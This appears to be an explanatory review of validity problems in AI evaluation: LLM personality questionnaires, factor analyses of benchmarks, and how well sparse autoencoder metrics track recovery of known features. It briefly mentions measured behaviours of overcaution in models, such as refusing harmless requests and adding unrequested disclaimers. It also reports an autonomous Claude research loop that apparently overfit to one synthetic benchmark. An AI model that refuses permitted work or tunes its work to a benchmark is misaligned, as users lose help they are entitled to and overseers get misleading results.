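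Among the open models, bias declined only slightly with model size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models had less bias. Their median bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion.

### When chance can pass the cutoff

To compare factor structures, researchers often use Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine between two lists of loadings:

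$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the loadings of item $i$ in the two groups. The coefficient is 1 if the loadings are proportional, but it can also be high when they are not. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in people, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in models. The order is reversed, yet $\varphi$ is 0.94, because all the loadings are positive and of similar size.

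Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured how high the coefficient $\varphi$ goes by chance. They had 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, answer a 68-item workplace survey as 100 real Lithuanian employees. They gave the models each employee's profile, such as age, position and education, but not the employee's answers. They extracted three factors from the models' answers to each of the survey's four questionnaires and paired them with the most similar factors in the answers of 263 employees. They then shuffled the item labels in the models' loadings 500 times and repeated the pairing each time, which gives the distribution of $\varphi$ when the items no longer correspond.

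| Questionnaire | Average $\varphi$ | Average $\varphi$ after shuffling | Models significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Every model with a usable factor solution for work performance passed, and the other seven had none. Work engagement has the highest raw congruence, but much of it is due to chance. Ten models had work engagement coefficients within the range of the shuffled data, some as high as 0.856. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė take 0.85 as the conventional threshold for an identical structure, so a model can pass it without matching people better than shuffled items might.

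Whether the models fail depends partly on the cutoff. Contreras requires 0.95, which none of those ten models reached. But that cutoff would also reject the average model on work performance, where the match with people is far better than chance. No single cutoff for $\varphi$ works for both questionnaires. Applying a cutoff from human psychometrics to language models is much like applying a metric validated on toy models to frontier models. The researcher has to check again what values $\varphi$ takes when the groups share no structure.

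Doing better than the shuffled data is also a much weaker requirement than equal loadings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried the more formal test based on changes in the comparative fit index, but excluded it from their scoring because the factor models did not converge reliably.

They also compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that imitates how often people choose each answer and how the answers correlate. A copula has no attitudes toward work, so it serves as a null control. They fitted it to the other 163 employees and scored its overall similarity to the human data from 0 to 1. It scored 0.82, about the same as the best language model, which scored 0.81. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

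*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up, extended the comparison to 47 text-generating models. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than sampling noise, and it scored higher in none. But the similarity score was too noisy to rank the best models against people. With only the 100 employees as the reference, a second sample of 100 real people averaged 0.79, and eight models scored higher. The follow-up also corrected the original scoring, which had mishandled the models' answers to reverse-keyed items. This changed the order of the models but not the main conclusion.

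In the first audit, forward- and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively for all 31 models that the researchers checked, as they do in people. Meyer and colleagues found otherwise, probably because they compared models with one another, whereas the audit compared simulated employees within one model. These employees differ in the attitudes that their profiles suggest, but any bias they share through the model does not affect the correlation. The same statistic can therefore indicate that traits drive the answers within each model and that bias drives them across models.

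### A questionnaire written for models

Human questionnaires may fail because traits such as extraversion do not describe models well. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about behaviours on which models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. A factor analysis gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

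The instrument did very well on the usual internal checks, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every factor and a congruence ($\varphi$) of at least 0.957 between the first 15 runs and the last 15. But both halves contain the same models, whose scores hardly changed from run to run, and the high congruence mostly reflects that stability. A strict confirmatory factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.53, where 1 is perfect.

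Contreras then compared the models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. Each model wrote 100 responses to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings can't explain this, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. People agreed most reliably about guardedness, or how cautious a model is, but the correlation for that trait was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

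Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words models wrote. If the construct is how a model behaves, the questionnaire's loading on it is close to zero for most of these traits, even when the answers are consistent.

Using other language models as judges could have hidden part of the problem. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three AI judges and at 0.18 with those of people. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If it is real, the AI ratings have something in common with the self-reports that the human ratings lack, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that the questionnaire is valid.

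### Factor models of capability benchmarks

Researchers also factor-analyse benchmark results, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as an item. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a general factor, meaning that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. This finding does not by itself show that the benchmarks measure one ability in all models.

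But a dominant factor can arise without any shared ability. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of the model's size, with variance 4, and a skill that only that benchmark requires, with variance 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 4/5 = 0.8, and a single factor explains 82% of the variance across ten of them. Among models of the same size, the correlations are zero and the factor disappears.

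Even if the general factor is a real ability, a pooled analysis estimates one loading per benchmark for all models, so it can't show whether a benchmark measures different things in small and large models. An arithmetic benchmark, for example, might mainly measure whether small models understand the question format and whether large ones calculate correctly. As long as both abilities improve with size, the benchmark will load on the general factor. To detect the change, researchers would have to analyze small and large models separately and compare the loadings.

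Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size dominates real benchmark data. In results from a public leaderboard of open models, the standard factor model produced a dominant factor that appears to be a proxy for size. Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities, and these influence the scores, with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than the standard model after accounting for complexity. It also predicted results on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. This improves estimates of capabilities, but a good fit across all language models doesn't rule out different loadings in small and large ones.

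Questionnaires produce a dominant factor too. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, and one component explained 47% of the variance in scores. The questionnaires cover subjects from empathy to cognitive style, so no single trait they were designed to measure can account for this component. It partly reflects how readily a model claims to have inner experiences and how far it avoids socially desirable answers. These and four other rated properties of the items explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component, so much of its meaning remains unknown.

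Equal scores can also have different causes. In one of the tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see them. Models always received the full history, yet several scored near zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score on one image version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same information. A low score therefore suggests limited memory in a person but difficulty using available information in a model.

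Analyses of differential item functioning could locate such changes in individual benchmark questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies the method to language versions of two benchmarks. On average, 48% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, functioned differently in another language than in English, as did 32% of those in MMLU. The average shift across both benchmarks was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

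No comparable analysis by model size or family appears to exist. One should be feasible for capability benchmarks, because recent small models often match the total scores of older large ones, although such pairs also differ in training data. Two of the questionnaire studies come closest. Meyer and colleagues split their models at 7.5 billion parameters and found almost the same relation between reverse-keying and consistency in both halves, so in that respect small models were a good guide to larger ones. Contreras repeated the factor analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. Most factors stayed much the same, but without OpenAI's four models, congruence fell to 0.61 for verbosity, the one trait on which self-reports had shown some sign of tracking behaviour.

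## Sparse autoencoder scores checked against synthetic features

Researchers know which features they put into synthetic activations, so they can check whether the scores used for sparse autoencoders on language models agree with how well an autoencoder recovers those features. They can also change the features and see whether the agreement holds. Questionnaire studies can't be checked this way because they have no independent record of a model's traits to compare the answers with.

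### Making and recovering known features

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, produces an activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with weak correlations between features, and switch a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make the most common feature active in about 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%.
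2. Apply the hierarchy. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which every parent has four children, down to the third generation below the root. Switch off any child, such as "golden retriever", whose parent, "dog", is off. If several siblings are on, keep one at random.
3. Give each active feature a strength, on average between 4 and 5, and make a child's strength rise with its parent's.
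4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results plus a constant vector.

Each activation contains 34 active features on average, and the sparse autoencoder receives only their sum. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, too few to give every feature its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they think dictionaries for language models are also always smaller than the number of features in the model.

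Two scores measure recovery. The first, *GT-MCC* (ground-truth mean correlation coefficient), pairs latents with features one to one to maximize their total cosine similarity, then averages the similarities across pairs. Suppose a dictionary has two latents, one pointing exactly along feature A and the other halfway between perpendicular features B and C. The second latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both B and C, so GT-MCC is $(1+0.71)/2 \approx 0.85$.

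*GT-F1* compares activity by treating each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If B and C are equally common and never occur together, the mixed latent detects B with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

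A latent can do well on one score and badly on the other. If it points in exactly the right direction but fires twice as often as it should, its cosine similarity is 1 but its F1 is 0.67. So even with complete ground truth, researchers have to decide whether quality means recovering a feature's direction or recovering when it fires.

### Whether rankings transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum test, but they also offer positive evidence for it, in the form of five patterns that other researchers had already seen on language models and that reappear on the synthetic data:

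- Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, have the best latents but reconstruct poorly.
- Matching pursuit sparse autoencoders, which select latents one at a time, reconstruct best but have poor latents.
- Ordinary probes trained on the activations detect features better than latents do, with an average F1 of 0.97 against 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder.
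- Letting more latents fire at once raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU, two leading designs, perform about equally well.

They conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models, meaning that a design that recovers synthetic features better than another will also recover a language model's features better. A separate claim is that a proxy score's calibration transfers, so that a given score indicates the same degree of recovery on a language model as on synthetic data. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, Matryoshka dictionaries might be the best in both settings even if a popular score ranked them last in one. The five patterns are evidence about how designs rank, but they provide little evidence about the calibration of any proxy.

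These results are also weaker evidence about designs than they seem. The synthetic benchmark includes hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had shown that these cause trouble for sparse autoencoders, and reproducing known patterns is easier than predicting new ones. Nobody can compute GT-MCC on a language model, so the ranking there rests on proxies. Matryoshka's good reputation comes largely from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), which ran eight evaluations on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Matryoshka did best on five of the eight, but two of those five, SCR and TPP, later did badly in an audit of SAEBench.

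The ranking is fairly stable within synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the features' overlap, correlations and frequency and the depth of the hierarchy, and Matryoshka generally still had the best latents, except when they made feature strengths vary much more. The oldest design, with the simple penalty on $\|z\|_1$, then had the highest GT-MCC. No one knows how much the strengths of a language model's true features vary.

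Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking on the same benchmark in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Of four designs, TopK, which allows exactly $k$ active latents per activation, recovered features best, and Matryoshka did worst, behind BatchTopK and JumpReLU. With $k$ at 20, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. They used their own training settings and a recovery score without one-to-one matching, and either could explain the different ranking.

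Korznikov and colleagues also built a smaller synthetic model, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs recovered almost none. When the frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in practice, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. After also testing TopK on a language model, they concluded that its advantage on synthetic data was an artifact of the simplified setup.

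The same experiment shows that explained variance can be a poor proxy for feature recovery. Explained variance, the most common score for sparse autoencoders, is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

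Gains on SynthSAEBench may not carry over to language models. In *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes letting Claude Opus 4.6 experiment in a loop to improve scores on the benchmark. GT-F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the ordinary probes, and GT-MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. GT-MCC had little room to improve, since a dictionary of this size reached only about 0.87 even when Chanin trained it with the true feature activations. Chanin suspected that Claude had partly fitted its design to this one synthetic model. Tests on language models were inconclusive, and one of the changes, an encoder that refines its estimate over several steps, seemed to break there at the setting that had worked on synthetic data. The available scores are so noisy that properly testing a single change could cost more than $1,000 in computing.

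### What the SAEBench scores compute

The audit, by Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, covers six evaluations from SAEBench that are supposed to reflect general quality.

*Sparse probing* tests how well a few latents predict a known label, such as whether a text is in French. It selects the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between French and other texts, trains a probe on those latents alone, and measures the probe's accuracy on new texts. A high score at small $k$ means that a few latents carry the concept. The standard version uses five datasets, while a later version, sae-probes, uses 113 and chooses the probe's settings more carefully.

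*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts by training a probe on biased data. If every doctor in the training texts is a man and everyone else is a woman, a probe for "doctor" can succeed by detecting gender. The evaluation then ablates the $N$ latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on balanced data:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

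$A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{ablated}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the ablation, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data. If these accuracies are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the ablation closes half of the gap and the score is 0.5.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It then ablates the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop in the other probes. If the "nurse" probe's accuracy drops by 0.20 and the others drop by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.15. SCR and TPP both usually use $N = 10$.

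The remaining two metrics need real language. In *autointerp*, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. *RAVEL* tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others, for instance making the model treat Paris as a Japanese city where people still speak French.

### Noise and training curves

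Repeated evaluations of the same sparse autoencoder should give similar scores. Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on a published sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2b, a model with roughly 2 billion parameters.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
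| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

The last column, 3.93 times the standard deviation, is how far apart two single-run scores must be to conclude at the 95% level that the dictionaries differ. For TPP, that distance is larger than the score.

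Chanin repeated the exercise on a smaller Gemma-2-2b dictionary and on dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and found a similar pattern overall, though the size of the error sometimes differed. For SCR with $N=500$, the standard deviation was 0.007 on Llama, 0.022 and 0.037 on the two Gemma dictionaries, and 0.060 on GPT-2 small. Strict invariance requires equal error variances, but the largest of these standard deviations is about nine times the smallest. Each estimate comes from only five runs, however.

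Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka dictionaries on Gemma-2-2b and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL's disentanglement score improved as training went on. TPP improved at $N=10$ but declined for all four dictionaries at $N=50$ and above. SCR also declined at $N=50$ and above, and for the BatchTopK dictionaries it declined at $N=10$ as well, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. Those declines are large relative to the published dictionary's average SCR score of 0.174.

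Chanin regards a score that falls during training as broken, because it implies that training makes a dictionary worse. The score probably is broken, but the dictionary could instead be getting better at reconstruction and worse at what SCR is supposed to measure. Training rewards reconstruction with few active latents, and feature absorption shows that this can work against clean separation of concepts. The true features of Gemma-2-2b are unknown, so nobody can tell which explanation is right for that model.

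Small differences between dictionaries are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the variants from noise, and four of those seven measured basic properties such as reconstruction error. The other three were two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's disentanglement score. For SCR and TPP at $N=10$, a different variant scored best from each starting point. With four equally good variants, that would happen by chance 38% of the time, so the result is consistent with a score that carries no information about them.

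### Agreement with the true features

To find out which scores track recovery, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Synthetic activations have no labels such as profession or language, so the evaluation tasks were built from synthetic features instead. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. A TPP task uses four sibling features from one tree, and an SCR task uses two features from different trees, one as the target and the other as the spurious attribute.

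The 4,096 latents can't cover all 16,384 features, and Chanin assumed that they learn roughly the 4,096 most common. Under that assumption, tasks about rarer features serve as null controls, because a dictionary should not earn a higher score for features it does not contain.

The table gives the rank correlation of each score with GT-MCC across the 35 trained dictionaries. A value of +1 means the score ranks the dictionaries in the same order as GT-MCC, and −1 means it ranks them in the reverse order.

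| Score and task | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing ($k$ = 1, 4, 16), single feature in the dictionary | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combination of features in the dictionary | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single feature outside the dictionary | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| TPP ($N$ = 10, 100, 500), features in the dictionary | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
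| TPP, features outside the dictionary | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does well on this test. It ranks dictionaries in roughly the right order on features they should contain, and its scores are nearly unrelated to quality on features they should not contain. TPP scores have no relation to quality at the usual setting, and at every setting they track quality better on the null controls than on the features TPP is supposed to test.

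SCR looks acceptable at $N=10$, but at $N=500$ better dictionaries get lower scores. If the 35 dictionaries were independent, the rank correlation of −0.64 at $N=500$ would be more than four standard errors from zero, which is too large to be noise. They come from only five designs, so they aren't fully independent, but the result would probably hold after correcting for that.

Even at $N=10$, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. Chanin built the perfect dictionary by hand, using the true directions of the 4,096 most common features as its latents and their true activations as its output. One possible reason for the low rank is that this dictionary keeps the spurious attribute in one or two latents, so most of the ten ablations remove something else. In a language model, a concept such as gender may be spread over many latents, in which case ablating ten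 or more makes more sense. The synthetic test may therefore make SCR look worse than a test on a real model would, but SCR's decline during training on Gemma-2-2b is separate evidence against it.

The good result for sparse probing also depends on how recovery is measured. With GT-F1 as the standard, its correlation for single features at $k=16$ is −0.22 instead of +0.49. Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure of recovery, which is lenient when the two disagree. They disagree partly because GT-F1 penalises latents that fire too often, while sparse probing doesn't, since its probe can learn a threshold for each latent.

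A metric can also rank dictionaries correctly without measuring how good they are. At $k=16$, almost every trained dictionary had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so dictionaries with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in recovery. On Gemma-2-2b, standard sparse probing gave an accuracy of about 0.85, though with five latents instead of 16. Using the synthetic results to convert that accuracy into a level of recovery would require extrapolating far below the range in which the relation was observed.

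### Four synthetic models compared

All of these correlations come from one synthetic model. To see whether they depend on its details, Chanin repeated the tests on three variants. One halves the probability that each feature fires, another multiplies it by 1.5, and the third makes the strengths of active features 2.5 times as variable. Everything else about the features stays the same, and so does the definition of GT-MCC. This amounts to an invariance test among toy models, with the advantage that the construct is known in every variant.

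Each variant has five newly trained dictionaries. The full panels add three deliberately damaged dictionaries and the perfect one. The table shows how GT-MCC correlates with sparse probing on single features in the dictionary at $k=16$ and with SCR at $N=10$.

| Synthetic model | Sparse probing, trained only | Sparse probing, full panel | SCR, trained only | SCR, full panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
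| Original | +0.49 | +0.58 | +0.65 | +0.64 |
| Features half as frequent | 0.00 | +0.68 | +0.30 | +0.55 |
| Features 1.5 times as frequent | +1.00 | +1.00 | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Strengths 2.5 times as variable | +0.90 | +0.98 | +0.90 | +0.64 |

Among trained dictionaries, SCR's correlation with the truth ranges from −0.10 to +0.90, depending on the synthetic model. A researcher would have trusted SCR after calibrating it only on the model with variable strengths, but rejected it after using only the model with frequent features. TPP's full-panel correlation on features in the dictionary also varies, from +0.18 in the original model to between +0.65 and +0.77 in the variants, where TPP would have passed as a decent score.

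Chanin argues that the swing in SCR goes far beyond what sampling noise could produce. The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. With only five dictionaries, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking already lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. A rough test uses Fisher's transformation, which makes the error of a correlation approximately normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

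Fisher's z-transformation converts the correlations of +0.90 and −0.10 to 1.47 and −0.10, a difference of 1.57. With $n=5$, each transformed value has a standard error of 0.71, so the difference has a standard error of 1.00. The two correlations are about 1.6 standard errors apart, short of the usual threshold of 2. The approximation is crude for five data points and slightly understates the standard error for rank correlations.

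The comparison is also between the highest and lowest of several values. If SCR had the same true correlation in all three variants, the same approximation implies that a gap this wide would appear between the extremes about a quarter of the time. Each variant also used only one random draw of tasks, while the original model used three. Chanin lists as a limitation that the comparison mixes real differences between models with noise from the random draw of tasks.

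Sparse probing's correlation varies just as much among the trained dictionaries, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relation between sparsity and GT-MCC in that variant, not to a failure of the score. This may be right, but five dictionaries are too few to conclude that one score fails and the other doesn't. The full panels are better evidence for sparse probing, because its correlation there never falls below +0.58. These panels include dictionaries that are broken or perfect by design, so they show that the score can distinguish very bad dictionaries from very good ones. They are less informative about the modest differences that researchers usually want to measure.

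Firing rates also seem to affect what sparse probing measures. For single features outside the dictionary, the full-panel correlation is +0.13 when features are half as frequent, +0.23 in the original model and +0.73 when they are 1.5 times as frequent. Chanin attributes this to probes detecting missing features through related latents. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "golden retriever". A probe for golden retrievers can still do better than chance by using the "dog" latent, and it will do better the more cleanly that latent represents dogs. If missing features fire often enough for the probe to learn such substitutes, its accuracy depends on the quality of the rest of the dictionary, and those features no longer serve as a null control even though the metric is the same.

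Another, simpler cause may be the number of examples. The tasks draw from a pool of 60,000 activations, and a feature that fires 0.05% of the time appears in only about 30 of them. Raising its frequency gives the probe more examples to learn from, which makes the probe's accuracy less noisy. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the variant with more variable strengths, where the correlation rose to +0.67 without any increase in the firing rates. These panels, too, are small, with nine dictionaries each, so the correlations of +0.13 and +0.73 are only about 1.4 standard errors apart.

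More dictionaries would make the correlations more precise, but the correlations would still not test calibration. A correlation can fall because the dictionaries in one group are more alike, even if the loading and intercept are the same everywhere. It can also stay high while the calibration changes. For example, a GT-MCC of 0.7 might go with a sparse probing accuracy of 0.90 in one synthetic model and 0.97 in another. Sparse probing could still rank dictionaries perfectly within each model, but the same accuracy would mean different things in the two models. The direct test is to plot the score against GT-MCC in each synthetic model and compare the lines. All the necessary quantities are known here, but Chanin compares the variants only by their rank correlations.

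### The step to language models

Chanin could not test autointerp or RAVEL against known features, because synthetic activations come with no text for a language model to describe and no language model whose answers could change. Both scores were reasonably repeatable, and both improved with training if RAVEL is judged by its disentanglement score. But a score can have both properties and still measure something other than feature recovery.

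The evidence from real models is also narrow. The training curves and the comparison of variants come from a single layer of Gemma-2-2b. Only the noise measurements cover other models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. None of this is evidence about a frontier model, and Chanin accepts that a score that passes every check might still be wrong on language models.

Karvonen and colleagues compared two language models of different sizes, Gemma-2-2b and Pythia-160M. Reconstruction trends were similar in both, but the scores that rely on labelled concepts, including sparse probing, SCR and TPP, showed substantially different patterns. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR, for example, was absent in the smaller model. They suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions less robustly, and note that the scores may also depend on scale. They therefore based their main comparisons on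 the larger model.

If the small model lacks a clear "nurse" feature, a low score may reflect the model's representations more than any fault in the dictionary. Alternatively, Matryoshka may be no better at recovering Pythia's features. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know the true features of at least one of the two models.

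## Sparse autoencoder scores on random networks and random dictionaries

The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can make a version that has learned none by replacing its trained weights with random numbers. This works for a model of any size. A sparse autoencoder trained on the random network can then serve as a null control, because the network has no learned features to recover.

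The average score of null controls estimates the intercept. Suppose they average 0.80 and a dictionary for the trained network scores 0.82. The difference of 0.02 is roughly the loading times the level of the construct. Either the dictionary recovered almost nothing, or it recovered a lot and the score barely changes with recovery. The score of 0.82 therefore can't show that the dictionary found learned features, even though it is high on a scale from 0 to 1.

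### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries with 64 latents per dimension, of which 32 could be active at once. At each size they compared the trained model with four variants:

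- **Step 0** has the weights the model started with, before any training.
- **Re-randomised, including embeddings** has random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as in the trained matrix.
- **Re-randomised, excluding embeddings** is the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matrix that produces the output.
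- **The control** has all the trained weights, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs, so the same word never looks the same twice.

Their main score was fuzzing, a form of autointerp in which the judging model (Llama 3.1 70B) sees texts with some tokens marked and decides from a latent's description whether the latent activates on those tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. They scored 100 latents per dictionary.

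In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Heap and colleagues print some latents from two early layers, where those from the trained model scored between 0.84 and 0.99 and those from the control between 0.46 and 0.57. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random networks, and often far lower for the control. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern when they used ten times as much training data on two of the models, and when they varied the size and sparsity of the dictionaries on another.

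The autointerp score separated trained from random networks better in small models. Random networks had relatively low scores for the 70-million-parameter Pythia, and the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autointerp clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and a study of chess-playing models in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A researcher who ran the null control only on a one-layer transformer would therefore have concluded that autointerp passes the control.

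This looks like a failure of scalar invariance, with an intercept that rises with model size, but the dictionaries also grew, from about 33,000 latents to about 262,000. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in a larger dictionary are more specific and so easier to describe. If so, dictionary size may raise the intercept more than network size does.

One measurement, the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Entropy is zero if a latent fires on a single token and higher if it fires on many. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. For example, a latent in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the token "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or sports shoes. A latent in layer 16 of the trained model fires on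 numbers, including house numbers in several European addresses, and has a fuzzing score of 0.96. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many tokens and still matched their descriptions well. However, entropy can't replace the fuzzing score, because it was also high in the control, whose latents have no describable pattern.

### What a random network passes on

Even a random network gives each token a fixed vector, and most tokens are rare, so its input already has sparse structure. Heap and colleagues show that a random layer can preserve such structure. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

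$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. A sparse autoencoder can look for them as before.

Random networks may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues made toy inputs with known features, and random noise with the same mean and spread but no features. Sparse autoencoders could reconstruct the toy inputs with far fewer active latents than the noise. After both passed through a small random network, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network's outputs are fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network. The experiments do not show which explanation matters more in the Pythia models.

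Whether a random network is a null control depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how well a dictionary recovers features the network learned, a random network's high score is misleading, because the network has learned no features. But the high score may be right if it is meant to measure how well a dictionary describes whatever sparse structure the activations have, since the dictionary may describe that structure well. The "trainers" latent, for example, detects a real property of the text. Heap and colleagues accept this, and do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the title of the 2026 conference version makes a narrower claim about metrics.

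### Toy models with more features

A dictionary can also score high when the data contains many features and it misses most of them. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, every design except TopK recovered only 7–9% of the features when their frequencies varied widely. BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, yet both explained 71% of the variance.

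Sparse autoencoders had done better in earlier toy checks. Korznikov and colleagues point out that those checks typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, while theirs has 32 times as many, which is closer to the size of the dictionaries researchers use on language models. In a check of the older kind by Heap and colleagues, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, a standard sparse autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly if it had enough latents and the right sparsity penalty.

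These two tests also differ in how many features are active at once. The average is 5 in the 256-dimensional model and 20 in the 100-dimensional one, so the second has many more active features relative to its dimensions. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once. A researcher who calibrated explained variance on the easier toy model could have concluded that a sparse autoencoder with good reconstruction also recovers the true features well, but this conclusion already fails in another toy model.

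### Frozen dictionaries

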